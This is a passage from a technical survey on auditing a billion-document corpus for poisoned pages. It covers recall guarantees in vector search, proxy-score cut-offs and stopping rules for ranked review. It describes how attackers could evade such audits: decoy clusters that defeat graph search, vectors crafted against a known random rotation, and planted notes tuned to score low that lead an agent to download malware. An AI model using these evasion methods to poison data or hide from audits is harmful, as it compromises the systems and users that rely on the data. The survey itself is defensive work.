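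3. If the queue is too long, keep only the closest vectors.
4. Stop when the search has scanned everything in the queue, and return the closest vectors found.

HNSW stacks several graphs. The bottom one contains every vector, and each higher one contains a small random share of the vectors below it. The search starts in the sparse top graph and follows links to vectors closer to the query until no link leads closer. It then drops down a level and repeats. It uses the full queue only in the bottom graph.

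DiskANN has a single graph. Indyk and Xu (2023), in *Worst-case Performance of Popular Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search Implementations*, describe how the usual, fast method builds it:

1. Give every vector random links.
2. Go through the vectors in random order. For each vector v, search the current graph for v and collect the vectors that the search scans as candidates for links.
3. Link v to the closest candidate, u. Discard every candidate that is more than α times closer to u than to v, since a search can reach it through u. The parameter α is usually 2. Repeat with the closest remaining candidate until none are left or v has its maximum number of links.
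4. Add links in the opposite direction, and prune again wherever a vector has too many.
5. Go through all the vectors a second time.

Building HNSW involves a similar pruning rule with α equal to 1.

Graph searches are fast because they skip most of the vectors, so their results give no evidence about what was missed. Recomputing exact distances for the results removes vectors that do not belong there but, as Loh and Lee point out, cannot reveal missing ones. A graph may even have no path to a vector. In one of their tests on a million vectors, about 4% of queries were unreachable in the HNSW graph.

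### Inputs on which graph search fails

Indyk and Xu built sets of points on which these searches find almost nothing until they have scanned about a tenth of the data. In the million-point version for DiskANN, all the points lie in a plane. A large grid contains 80% of them, and two smaller grids contain 10% each. The query's five nearest neighbours lie apart from all three grids.

The search starts in the large grid. One small grid is fairly close to the query but has no links to the five neighbours, while the other is farther away but has links to them. The search always scans the closest vector in its queue, so it goes through the whole nearer grid before turning to the other. If the queue holds fewer vectors than the nearer grid, the search ends before it reaches the farther one.

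They ran the original developers' code on sets of 100,000 to two million points. In most cases DiskANN found none of the five neighbours until its queue held about 10% of the data, and then it found all five. HNSW also did badly on a variant with chains of points connecting the grids. With the queue set to exactly 10% of the data, average recall was 0.0 for DiskANN, 0.1 for HNSW and 0.42 for the best of the ten graph methods they tested.

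One variant of DiskANN escapes. Its slow construction method considers every other vector as a candidate for links, not only those that a search happens to scan. The pruning rule then guarantees that, for any vectors v and w, either v links to w or v links to some vector at least α times closer to w. This limits how badly a search can do:

1. Let D be the distance from the query to its true nearest neighbour, and d the distance from the query to the vector the search has reached. That vector is at most d + D from the neighbour.
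2. It links either to the neighbour itself or to a vector within (d + D) ÷ α of it.
3. The next vector the search scans is therefore at most (d + D) ÷ α + D from the query.
4. Repeating this brings the distance down towards D × (α + 1) ÷ (α − 1), which is 3D when α is 2.

On the hard inputs, this variant found the exact nearest neighbour in at most two steps. But building its graph with a simple implementation takes time proportional to n³, and Indyk and Xu's implementation took several hundred hours for more than 100,000 points. That is far too slow for a billion documents. The guarantee is also weak for an audit, since the search may return a vector three times as far away as the true nearest neighbour.

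The speed guarantee also weakens quickly as the data's intrinsic dimension d increases, where d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the points spread out. The limit on the number of links per vector includes a factor of (4α)^d, which exceeds a billion when α is 2 and d is 10. Using a related measure of dimension, Loh and Lee estimated values between 16 and 96 for eight real datasets.

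Indyk and Xu stress that their inputs do not contradict the good results of these indexes on standard benchmarks. They leave open whether someone could choose queries that cause the same failure on real data. An attacker might need to control less than a tenth of a corpus, because in their construction the search fails whenever the cluster of decoys is larger than the queue, and a practical queue may hold only a few hundred vectors. Real documents would add other links and perhaps other routes, so such an attack might not work, but the possibility is a reason to test an index.

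### Average recall and recall for each query

Operators usually tune an index by lengthening its queue or searching more of its clusters until average recall on test queries reaches a target. Loh and Lee measured how many queries fell short in indexes tuned this way to an average recall of 0.99. They used HNSW and two indexes that divide the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters nearest the query.

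When the queries resembled the stored vectors and the search returned 100 neighbours, 5.0% to 19.2% of the queries had recall below 0.99. Many of these queries could have missed only a few neighbours, since missing two of the 100 lowers recall to 0.98.

Results were much worse for queries unlike the stored vectors, such as text descriptions used to find images or real questions used to find passages. When Loh and Lee tuned the indexes on stored vectors, without a log of real queries, 51.4% to 99.6% of these queries had recall below 0.99, and 8.1% to 95.8% had recall below 0.9. In the worst case they report, with ten neighbours per query, average recall fell to 0.37. Tuning on a separate set of 1,000 real queries brought the share below 0.99 back to 4.5% to 18.7% where the index could reach the target average at all. Safety auditors are likely to be in the worse position, because their queries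 describe rare and strange documents and they have no large log of similar queries to tune on.

Adding and removing documents also lowers recall. In one of the cluster indexes, the share of queries with recall below 0.99 rose from 13.5% to 22.3% after five rounds that each replaced 10% of the vectors. Conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses sample queries, limits the average recall loss over similar queries, but particular queries can still fail every time.

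### A guarantee for every query

Loh and Lee's index, PQR-Search (per-query recall search), guarantees that for any given query, recall falls below the required level with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds without assumptions about the data or about which queries are typical. The only randomness comes from a rotation drawn when the index is built.

To build the index, the program groups the vectors into clusters and subtracts the cluster's centre from each vector. It applies the random rotation to what remains and stores a short code consisting only of the signs of the coordinates. A search for a query's k nearest neighbours then goes as follows:

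1. Compute exact distances to all vectors in the two nearest clusters. Take the k-th smallest as the search radius. At least k vectors lie within this radius, so the true k nearest neighbours do too.
2. For the vectors in all other clusters, estimate the distance from the short code. Discard a vector only if it would lie outside the radius even after adding a margin for error. Some vectors are so far from the radius that simple geometry rules them out without this test.
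3. Compute exact distances for the remaining vectors, shrinking the radius as closer ones turn up, and return the k nearest.

Unlike a graph search, this procedure rules out every vector it does not return. It loses a true neighbour only if the error in the estimate exceeds the margin. Because the rotation is random, the distribution of that error is known exactly and is the same for all data. The builder can therefore choose a margin that keeps the probability of losing any one true neighbour to at most β.

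With k true neighbours, the search loses at most kβ on average. If the required recall allows m losses, the search fails when it loses at least m + 1. By Markov's inequality, the chance of that is at most kβ ÷ (m + 1), so setting β to δ(m + 1) ÷ k keeps the chance of failure to at most δ. For 100 neighbours, a required recall of 90% and a δ of 1%, the search fails if it loses at least 11 neighbours, so β can be 0.11%. If the search has to return all 100, β must be 0.01%.

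An auditor often does not know how many neighbours to ask for and would prefer to retrieve every vector within a fixed distance. The method can do this, but β must then be δ divided by the number of vectors in the corpus, which is one in 100 billion for a billion vectors and a δ of 1%. Because the error is close to normally distributed, reducing β from 0.01% to this level only increases the required margin from about 3.7 standard deviations to about 6.7.

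Loh and Lee checked the guarantee by repeatedly drawing new rotations, because one rotation is not enough to measure how often a particular query would fail. Across 168 settings with required recalls below 100%, recall fell short in 45 of 4,176,000 trials. They then tested exact search on the two datasets with the highest failure rates, running every query under 1,000 rotations with a δ of 1%. No query failed more than five times.

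These rates are so far below δ that the test could be missing failures, so the team also built artificial data on which the theory predicts a failure rate close to δ. With δ at 1%, the measured rate was 0.95% to 0.97%. When they deliberately used margins suited to a δ of 5%, the rate rose to between 4.69% and 4.86%, so the test can detect a guarantee that is too loose.

The guarantee slows search less than one might expect. PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query as HNSW tuned to average recall, and 1.3 times as long to process batches of queries. In batches, it was 26 times faster than comparing every query with every vector using FAISS, a standard library. It was also 27 to 76 times faster than PUFFINN, an older hashing index that guarantees each true neighbour a minimum chance of being found.

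An auditor may not need an index. On 100 million vectors of 96 to 128 dimensions, exhaustive search with FAISS answered between 8 and 12 queries per second on a 32-core machine. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 1,000 queries against a billion such vectors would take about 15 to 20 minutes. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions would take several hours and far more memory. A one-off audit doesn't need the millisecond responses that search engines do, so it can use exhaustive search and avoid the loss of recall from an approximate index.

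### Keeping the rotation secret

The guarantee holds only if neither the queries nor the stored documents depend on the rotation. An adversary who has seen the rotation or the codes can design a vector that the search is certain to discard. Loh and Lee tested this on synthetic data with a δ of 5%. They chose which vectors to insert after looking at the rotation, and 67 of 68 queries failed. When they kept the same inserted vectors but used 24 fresh rotations, the failure rate averaged 0.49%.

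In an audit for poisoned data, the auditor can therefore prevent attackers from writing pages that exploit the rotation by freezing the corpus before drawing the rotation from a secret seed. Using a published default seed would remove that protection, as would reusing one index for years while people who can query it and observe the results add new pages.

Follow-up queries depend on earlier results, so in principle they also depend on the rotation. Loh and Lee prove a limit for a closely related case, where the results of earlier exact searches determine which documents are added to the index. If the results of j earlier queries have influenced the index, the next query fails with probability at most (1 + j)δ.

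Their argument also works for follow-up queries. Suppose the auditor sets every search to return exact results and chooses each query based only on the results so far. Until a search fails, those results are the same under every rotation, and so are the queries. The sequence is in effect fixed in advance, so the chance that any of 1,000 queries fails is at most 1,000δ. Keeping this bound at 5% requires a δ of 0.005% per query. This is practical, since a δ of 0.01% took only 1.37 times as long as a δ of 1%, and a δ of one in 100 million took 2.25 times as long.

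As with hashing, a query that fails once may keep failing until the auditor draws a new rotation and recomputes the codes.

### A lower bound that has lost its support

PQR-Search tests almost every vector, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. Loh and Lee argued that no index with such a guarantee could do much better in the worst case. They proved that if the *strong exponential time hypothesis* (SETH) is true and the vectors have somewhat more than log n dimensions, no index built in polynomial time can answer every query in time n^(1 − ε), for any fixed ε above zero.

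Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula. SETH is the hypothesis that, when the formula's clauses can be long enough, no algorithm solves this problem much faster than trying all 2^n assignments. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted SETH and the weaker exponential time hypothesis with an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a separate refutation.

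Loh and Lee's bound has therefore lost its support, but this alone does not give a faster search. The proof turns a fast nearest-neighbour index into a fast algorithm for satisfiability. Its usual form splits the variables into two halves, writes a vector for each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to each half, and looks for a matching pair. The same argument does not turn a fast algorithm for satisfiability into a fast index. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the theorist Lance Fortnow says that results derived from the two hypotheses may still be true. One of his examples is a bound on finding orthogonal vectors, a problem closely related to nearest-neighbour search.

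The new algorithm also doesn't speed up anything in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Loh and Lee also prove bounds that do not rely on SETH. These count how many hidden cells a search must open when it can learn what a cell holds only by opening it. A search that may lose m neighbours with failure probability δ must open, on average, at least a share

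1 − δ^(1/(m+1))

of the cells. For exact results with a δ of 5%, that is 95% of them. If the search may lose ten neighbours and δ is 1%, it is about 34%. A search that makes no random choices must open all but m.

The formula is almost the same as the one for the size of a random sample from the excluded pool, and for a similar reason. If a missed item could be anywhere, it can be ruled out only by checking. But real vectors carry information about one another, and PQR-Search uses this information to rule out vectors from a short code or from the distance to a cluster's centre. It was faster than exhaustive search in all 52 main comparisons, so the worst case is a poor guide to search speed on ordinary data.

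### Near neighbours and target items

Whether a query's neighbours include the target items depends on the *embedding model*, which turns each text into a vector before anyone writes a query. For example, the vectors of the planted programmer's notes probably lie among those of ordinary software notes, far from a query such as "instructions that make an agent download malware".

Weller and colleagues prove that vectors of a given length can separate only a limited number of different sets of documents. Suppose that for every possible set of k documents there is a query that scores each member at least 2γ higher than every other document, where all vectors have length 1. The proof counts how many such queries can fit:

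1. Take two different sets. Some document is in one but not the other, and the reverse is true of another document. The two queries must rank this pair in opposite orders, each by a margin of 2γ.
2. This forces the two query vectors to be at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a single ball of radius 1 + γ.
4. Comparing volumes in d dimensions, the number of sets can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d.

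With γ at 0.1, separating every possible set of 100 documents in a corpus of a billion requires at least 713 dimensions. For sets of 250, as in the running example, the lower bound is 1,688. Large search engines mostly use vectors with fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest vectors used in research have around 4,096.

The theorem does not rule out retrieving a particular set of 250 poisoned documents. It concerns separating every set, whereas an auditor needs only one, can run many different queries and can read far beyond the top 250 results. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which kinds of sets will cause failures.

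Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem. Their LIMIT test has 50,000 short documents listing what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes X?", each with two correct documents. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20% of the correct documents in their top 100 results. BM25 was nearly perfect because the questions and documents used the same words. Too few dimensions cannot fully explain the models' failure. The researchers could construct 12-dimensional vectors that retrieved the correct documents for every question in a 46-document version, yet real models with many more dimensions failed on it. Training a model on similar questions raised its recall in the top ten results only from near zero to 2.8%.

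Methods that store several vectors per document do better. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) constructs families of queries and documents for which a single vector per document must be exponentially large to rank all the relevant documents first, while several vectors of moderate total size are enough. Multi-vector models also did consistently better on the paper's test built from these examples. On LIMIT, a multi-vector model clearly beat the single-vector models but was still far from solving the task.

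The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) also describes hidden documents, which cannot be the nearest neighbour of any query vector, and notes that outliers are especially likely to be lost. Documents can be hidden when an index ranks by dot product and vectors differ in length, since a vector surrounded by others never has the highest score. Scaling all vectors to the same length prevents this, because a query identical to a document's vector then ranks that document first. But the auditor still has to think of a text whose vector is close to the document's.

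Word matching and vector search fail on different documents, so auditors can run both and keep everything that either finds. Vector search handled changed wording better in the synonym test, and BM25 found documents in LIMIT that vector search missed. Both methods will still miss a document that uses unexpected words and has an unremarkable vector.

A model that reads the question and the documents together does not have this limitation. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions of the small test at once, and it answered every question correctly. The best embedding model found less than 60% of the correct documents in its top two results.

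## Cut-offs on a cheap model's scores

Running a strong model over a billion documents is expensive, so a common compromise combines a cheap model with an oracle:

1. A cheap model reads every document and gives it a proxy score between 0 and 1.
2. The oracle labels a random sample.
3. A program uses those labels to pick a cut-off. Documents that score below it go into the excluded pool.

A cut-off of zero has 100% recall but excludes nothing. The program therefore searches for the highest cut-off at which recall reaches the required level with probability at least 1 − δ over random draws of the sample.

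### Why the obvious cut-off fails

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, introduced this design with a system called SUPG. They were working with biologists who had nine months of video of flowers, about 1.4 billion frames. Fewer than 0.1% of the frames showed a hummingbird, and the biologists wanted to find at least 90% of those frames.

The obvious method is to label a uniform random sample and take the highest cut-off that keeps 90% of the sample's target items. Kang and colleagues ran this method 100 times on each of several datasets. It missed the required recall in up to half of the runs, and on a set of hummingbird photographs recall sometimes fell below 20%.

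Recall in a sample can be higher or lower than recall in the whole dataset, and this method leaves no margin for the difference. Target items were rare in the photographs, with 50 hummingbirds among 50,000 images, so labelling 1,000 images finds one hummingbird on average. If the sample contains only one, the cut-off is set at its score, and true recall could be anything from 2% to 100%.

Reusing an old cut-off on new data is no safer. The team used every label for the original photographs to set a cut-off that gave 95% recall. When they applied the same cut-off to foggy versions of those photographs, recall fell to 54%.

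SUPG adds a margin by demanding more than the required recall in the sample:

1. Find the highest cut-off that reaches the required recall in the sample.
2. Estimate the numbers of target items above and below it, with a margin of error for each.
3. Work out what recall the sample would show if it happened to contain too many of the items above and too few of those below.
4. Use the highest cut-off whose recall in the sample reaches this raised figure.

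Recall can only fall as the cut-off rises, so one correction is enough no matter how many cut-offs the program considers. But the margins come from a normal approximation, so the guarantee becomes exact only as the sample grows without limit, and its error at any particular sample size is unknown.

### Importance sampling and the square root

In a uniform sample from a corpus with few target items, nearly every label is negative. SUPG therefore uses importance sampling, which draws high-scoring documents more often, and gives each hit among them less weight to compensate. A target item that was ten times as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling counts as a tenth of an item.

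Drawing documents in proportion to their scores seems natural, but Kang and colleagues prove that the square root of the score is better. The proof assumes *calibrated* scores, meaning that among documents with a score of 0.2, for example, 20% are target items. For an estimate of prevalence, it goes as follows:

1. Let N be the number of documents, aᵢ the score of document i, and wᵢ the probability of picking it in any one draw. A hit on document i counts as 1 ÷ (N × wᵢ), which makes the average over all draws correct in expectation.
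2. The variance of one draw is the sum of aᵢ ÷ (N² × wᵢ) over all documents, minus the square of the prevalence. Only the sum depends on how the program samples.
3. With uniform sampling, wᵢ is 1/N and the sum equals the average score.
4. With sampling in proportion to the score, the sum also equals the average score. There are more hits, but the occasional hit on a low-scoring document counts so heavily that it cancels the gain.
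5. The sum is smallest when wᵢ is proportional to √aᵢ. It then equals the square of the average √aᵢ, which is never more than the average score.

The program should therefore draw a document with a score of 0.81 nine times as often as one with a score of 0.01, not 81 times as often.

In the running example, suppose each of the million candidates has a score of 0.0002 and each of the other 999 million documents has a score of 0.00000005. These scores match the 200 target items among the candidates and the 50 among the other documents. Estimating the total number of target items with a standard error of 20% takes about 100 million uniform draws, or 23 million with square-root weights. About 94% of the weighted draws still go to the low-scoring documents, because most of the uncertainty is there.

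If the scores are poorly calibrated, SUPG keeps its asymptotic guarantee but uses labels less efficiently. It also draws 10% of its sample uniformly at random, so even a document with a score of zero can be included.

### When one hit stands for 99,900 documents

Suppose 10,000 uniform draws fall among the 999 million low-scoring documents, so each draw represents 99,900 documents. The table gives the estimated number of missed items and two upper limits on that number, both nominally at 95% confidence.

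| Hits in 10,000 draws | Estimated missed count | Limit by normal approximation | Exact limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 299,000 |
| 1 | 99,900 | 264,000 | 474,000 |

If 50 target items are missing, the sample has a 99.95% chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimate zero. The normal approximation computes its margin of error from the variation among the labels, so when every label is negative, the margin is zero too. The program would then certify 100% recall when true recall is 80%. The exact limit is valid but useless, since with 200 items found it guarantees only that recall is at least 0.07%.

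About one sample in 2,000 contains a hit, and the estimated missed count then jumps to 99,900. Over many samples the estimates average 50, which is correct, but no single sample gives an estimate near 50.

### Betting tests and repeated looks

Small samples do cause failures in practice. Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025), in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, report cases in which SUPG missed its target more than 75% of the time with δ set to 10%. Their own system, BARGAIN, uses a test that is valid at any sample size, based on work by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. For a required recall of 95% at a given cut-off, a test of this kind works like a series of bets:

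1. Start with a capital of 1, draw documents uniformly at random and have the oracle label them.
2. Before each target item turns up, bet part of the capital that it will score above the cut-off, at odds that would be fair if recall were exactly 95%. At the highest possible stake, a win multiplies the capital by 1/0.95, or about 1.053, and a loss wipes it out.
3. Certify the cut-off if the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a δ of 5%.

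If recall is below 95%, the bets lose money on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ.

Even at the highest stake, it takes 59 wins in a row to turn 1 into 20. Tests used in practice have smaller stakes, so that a loss doesn't wipe out the whole balance, and therefore need more wins. In the running example, a uniform sample would have to include about 236 million documents to contain 59 target items. Zeighami and colleagues prove that when a dataset has few target items, no method can guarantee recall and also keep the candidate set precise. BARGAIN therefore offers a weaker recall guarantee, designed to hold on realistic data but not in the worst case.

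Ville's inequality covers every moment at once, so this test, like the confidence sequences in the discussion of sampling, is *anytime-valid*: the auditor can stop after any label. An ordinary test allows only one look. Consider three ordinary tests of 95% recall, which pass if:

- none of 59 labelled target items falls below the cut-off;
- at most one of 93 does;
- at most two of 124 do.

If recall is just under 95%, each test alone wrongly passes no more than 5% of the time. But an auditor who starts with 59 items and, after each failure, extends the same sample to the next size will wrongly pass at some point 9.3% of the time. If the auditor can keep extending the sample without limit, that probability approaches 100%.

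### Conformal risk control

Another method, conformal risk control, needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. To apply it to recall, the auditor collects n known target items and counts how many of them, k, score below each possible cut-off. For a required recall of 95%, the auditor uses the highest cut-off at which (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) is at most 5%.

With 19 known items, k has to be zero, so the cut-off is the lowest of their scores. If a new target item is like the other 19, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the new item has a 1/20 chance of falling below the cut-off.

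That 5% is an average over both the calibration data and the new item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. If many auditors each drew their own 19 items, their recalls would average 95%, but about 38% of those recalls would be below 95%. Reducing that 38% to 5% takes 59 items, the same number as in the betting test.

The method also requires the known and new items to be *exchangeable*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the items are reordered. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) warns that real data may violate this assumption. An audit for poison very likely violates it, because the poisoned pages an auditor already knows about were probably easier to find than the rest. If the known pages also score higher, true recall will be lower than promised.

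Finally, the controlled quantity must change in only one direction as the cut-off moves. Recall meets this condition, but precision can rise and fall. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition the method can miss its target by any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves an approximate guarantee without it. The excess error scales as √(log m ÷ n), where m is the number of cut-offs and n is the number of calibration examples.

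### An audit of the guarantees

Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIS*, tested whether systems of this kind meet their guarantees. They examined LOTUS, which extends SUPG to questions written in ordinary language, and ScaleDoc, which trains a small scoring model for each question. Both systems accept documents that score above an upper cut-off, send those in the middle to the oracle and reject those below a lower cut-off, which is the only one of the two that affects recall.

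The team ran each system 1,000 times on each of 42 benchmarks, which had between 1,000 and 973,085 records each. They counted a guarantee as broken when the runs showed, with statistical confidence, that the true failure rate was above δ. With a target of 95% and a δ of 5%, LOTUS broke its guarantee on 90.5% of the benchmarks and ScaleDoc on 64.3%. On the benchmarks where each system broke its guarantee, LOTUS missed its target in an average of 86% of runs and ScaleDoc in 38%. A version of BARGAIN extended to two cut-offs did not break its guarantee on any benchmark.

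These figures also depend on precision. LOTUS had to reach 95% on both precision and recall, and the audit records the lower of the two, which had a median of 60%. ScaleDoc promises a level of F1, a single score that combines precision and recall.

Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* that LOTUS met its target in 98.2% of their runs. This doesn't contradict the audit, because they had modified LOTUS to guarantee accuracy, the share of all documents that get the right label. In the running example, a filter that rejects everything is more than 99.9999% accurate but has zero recall. Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki (2026) argue in *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* that BARGAIN and ScaleDoc are too cautious and send too many documents to the oracle. Their evidence also concerns accuracy, so it doesn't justify smaller margins for an auditor searching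 for rare items.

Marchant and colleagues looked for the causes in the systems' papers and code, although they did not measure how much each one contributed:

- **Many cut-offs tested at once.** A program that tries many cut-offs and keeps the most aggressive one that passes will tend to pick one that passed by luck. ScaleDoc makes no correction for this, and neither does LOTUS in its final search for the lower cut-off.
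- **Normal approximations on skewed data.** When the highest-scoring documents in the sample are all target items, the margin LOTUS uses for its upper cut-off shrinks to zero. This is the same failure as in the sample of 10,000 with no hits.
- **Missing weights.** LOTUS draws an importance sample, but its released code leaves out the weights when it computes precision.
- **A margin that exists only in the proof.** ScaleDoc's paper derives a safety margin that depends on δ, but neither its published algorithm nor its code subtracts that margin or even takes δ as an input.

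### How ACTIS avoids these failures

Marchant and colleagues' system, ACTIS, considers 50 lower and 500 upper cut-offs, or 25,000 pairs. Dividing a δ of 5% equally among the pairs would give each pair two in a million. Even with no misses, a test of 95% recall would then need at least 256 target items, instead of 59.

ACTIS tests recall separately, using half of δ. It starts from the lowest cut-off, where recall is certain to be 100%, and moves up until a test fails. Because it tests in this order, it does not have to divide that half among the cut-offs, as with the nested searches in the discussion of sampling. It then tests the upper cut-offs for precision, starting from the top.

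Labels arrive in batches of 100. ACTIS repeats the tests after each batch and stops when more labels would probably cost more than they save, so it needs tests that allow repeated looks. The system has two versions with different guarantees:

- ACTIS-U samples uniformly and uses a betting test, which is valid at every sample size.
- The default version uses importance sampling and a test called a Gaussian mixture, which is valid only asymptotically.

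Betting works poorly with importance sampling because the stakes must be small enough to survive a loss with the largest possible weight, so the capital grows slowly.

The team added three safeguards to protect the default version in small samples. A single label can't be enough to pass a test, the labels must show a minimum amount of variation, and the number of misses must also pass a binomial test. Without them, this version broke its guarantee in 3.6% of the scenarios at a δ of 5%, with failure rates as high as 23%, but with them it kept the guarantee in every scenario. This is good evidence for data like the benchmarks, but not a proof. Under importance sampling, even the binomial test assumes that target items are spread evenly among the documents on each side of the cut-off.

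### Where a good proxy helps and where it cannot

The table shows the share of records that three methods sent to the oracle for a target of 95% and a δ of 5%. Proxy quality is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every target item scores above every other record.

| Benchmark | Target items | Proxy quality | ACTIS, default | ACTIS-U | BARGAIN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
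| Hummingbird photographs | 0.1% | 0.98 | 19.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Employee relationships in text | 2.4% | 0.79 | 32.1% | 54.4% | 51.3% |
| A question about PubMed texts | 0.6% | 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Importance sampling finds target items quickly when the proxy is good, and the default version then needs far fewer labels, but all three methods label everything if the proxy barely separates the two classes. For the same PubMed question, a small Llama model was an even worse proxy than the one in the table. Its scores averaged about 0.51, although only 0.6% of the texts were target items.

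The hummingbird result can't be a worst-case guarantee. Recall falls below 95% if three of the 50 hummingbirds are missing. By the N₀/m bound on sampling, ruling that out, regardless of where the three are, takes about 15,000 labels on average, and ACTIS used only about 9,800. It could use fewer because hummingbirds score high. If three of them were scattered at random among the low-scoring images, then at least half the time ACTIS would label none of them, reject all three and still certify 95% recall.

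An attacker can try to create this situation by testing drafts against a similar model until they score low. The programmer's notes that Hu and colleagues planted might score low even without that testing.

Importance sampling can then require more labels than uniform sampling. In SUPG, only the 10% of draws that are uniform can select a document with a score of zero. Ruling out 250 such documents among 999 million would take about 119 million labels, compared with 11.9 million for a uniform sample. ACTIS would need at most about 30 million, because it makes 40% of its draws uniformly and raises scores of zero slightly before computing its weights. If an auditor expects an attacker, they can avoid the extra labeling by using the scores only to choose the candidates and certifying the result with a uniform sample of the excluded pool.

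## Ranked review and when to stop

A cut-off of the kind just described applies to scores that stay fixed. In technology-assisted review, the scores change as the reviewers work. Besides legal teams, medical researchers use this method for systematic reviews, which try to collect all the studies on a question. It runs as a loop, as Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) describe in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*:

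1. Start with a known target item or a small labelled sample.
2. Train a classifier on all the labels so far.
3. Use it to rank every unread document.
4. Have reviewers label the top batch, typically a few hundred documents.
5. Add the new labels to the training data and go back to step 2.

Target items tend to turn up early and then become rarer, so the gain curve, which plots items found against documents read, rises steeply and then flattens. The documents still unread when reviewers stop become the excluded pool, so the stopping rule determines recall. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, 57 of 96 reviews that excluded records automatically did not state their stopping rule.

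### Why a dry spell proves little

A common rule is to stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated this rule on the records of completed reviews, and recall fell below 95% in 39% of runs (*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, 2020). In the worst 5% of runs, recall could be as low as 53% (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria*, 2024).

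A long run of irrelevant documents suggests a low elusion rate, but that is weak evidence of high recall when target items are as rare as in the running example.

The documents in a dry spell are the ones the classifier ranked highest, so the run is better evidence than a random sample if the classifier can recognise every kind of target item. But suppose the 250 target items are 150 pages of gibberish and 100 planted programmer's notes. Training a classifier on the gibberish doesn't teach it to rank the notes above ordinary software pages. The dry spell begins when the gibberish runs out, and it is almost no evidence about the notes. More training doesn't help until a reviewer happens to label a note, after which the classifier may quickly find the others.

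Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, often saw gain curves flatten and then rise again, and most stopping rules ended screening too early, during the flat stretch. They suspect the curve rises again when the classifier reaches a new cluster of relevant records. A larger random sample at the start seemed to help, and they used 500 records. But in the running example, a random sample of that size has a one in 8,000 chance of containing even one target item.

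### Rules based on the gain curve

The knee method looks for a bend in the gain curve, defined as the point farthest from a straight line between the start and the current position. The program divides the rate of finds before that point by the rate since, counting one extra find in the later stretch to avoid dividing by zero. Once the team has read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 target items, the team stops when the ratio reaches 6. With fewer finds, the ratio has to be higher.

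If the first 1,000 documents include all 150 gibberish pages, evenly spaced, the early rate is 0.15 per document. After another 40 irrelevant documents, the ratio is 0.15 × 40 = 6. The review stops at its next check with 60% recall, and all 100 notes stay in the corpus.

The budget method also waits for a ratio of 6, but it requires much more reading first. The team must read at least ten times the corpus size divided by the number of items found, unless it reaches 75% of the corpus. With 150 finds in a billion documents, that is about 67 million documents. The team could still miss the notes if the classifier ranks 67 million other pages above them. Both methods were designed for a required recall of 70%, and Yang and colleagues see no clear way to adapt them to other levels.

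Another rule is to stop the review after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for each item found. The 2,399 comes from the sample size for estimating elusion to within two percentage points. In a corpus of a billion documents, with 200 items found, the review would end after 2,639 documents.

### Rules that extrapolate

Other rules estimate how many target items remain. The simplest method is to label a random sample at the start and scale up the result. In an example from *When to stop reviewing*, finding five relevant studies in a sample of 100 from 10,000 suggests a total of 500. This method works badly even when relevant documents are common. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen considered a corpus of 20,000 documents with 500 relevant ones and a sample of 1,000. A team aiming for 95% recall would stop too early 48% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the estimate would be so high that the team would read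 the whole corpus.

Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, extrapolate from the falling rate of finds:

1. Measure the rate of finds in a window that slides along the documents read so far.
2. Fit a declining curve to these rates, if there are enough finds and the fit is good.
3. Extend the curve over the unread documents. The area under it is the expected number of remaining target items.
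4. Treat the actual number as random, following a Poisson distribution with that mean, and take a high value from the distribution as an upper limit.
5. Stop if the number found is a large enough share of the number found plus this limit.

They tried several curves, including exponential decay, a power law and a hyperbolic curve that petroleum engineers use to predict oil well output. The choice matters a lot when most of the corpus is unread. Suppose a team has read a million of a billion documents and found 200 target items. It is now finding one per 100,000 documents, and this rate is halving about every 700,000 documents. An exponential curve predicts ten more items, for a recall of 95%. A power law with the same current rate and speed of decline predicts 69 more, for a recall of 74%. The Poisson limit allows for chance variation around the chosen curve, but not for error in the choice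 of curve.

Yang and colleagues' Quant rule adds up the classifier's probabilities for the unread documents. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the sum estimates the number of target items left. But with 999 million unread documents, an average error of one in ten million changes the estimate by about 100 items. Their QuantCI rule adds a margin for chance but computes it from the same probabilities.

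### A hypergeometric test

The main proposal of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen is to test whether recall is still too low:

1. Pause the ranked review and draw unread documents at random.
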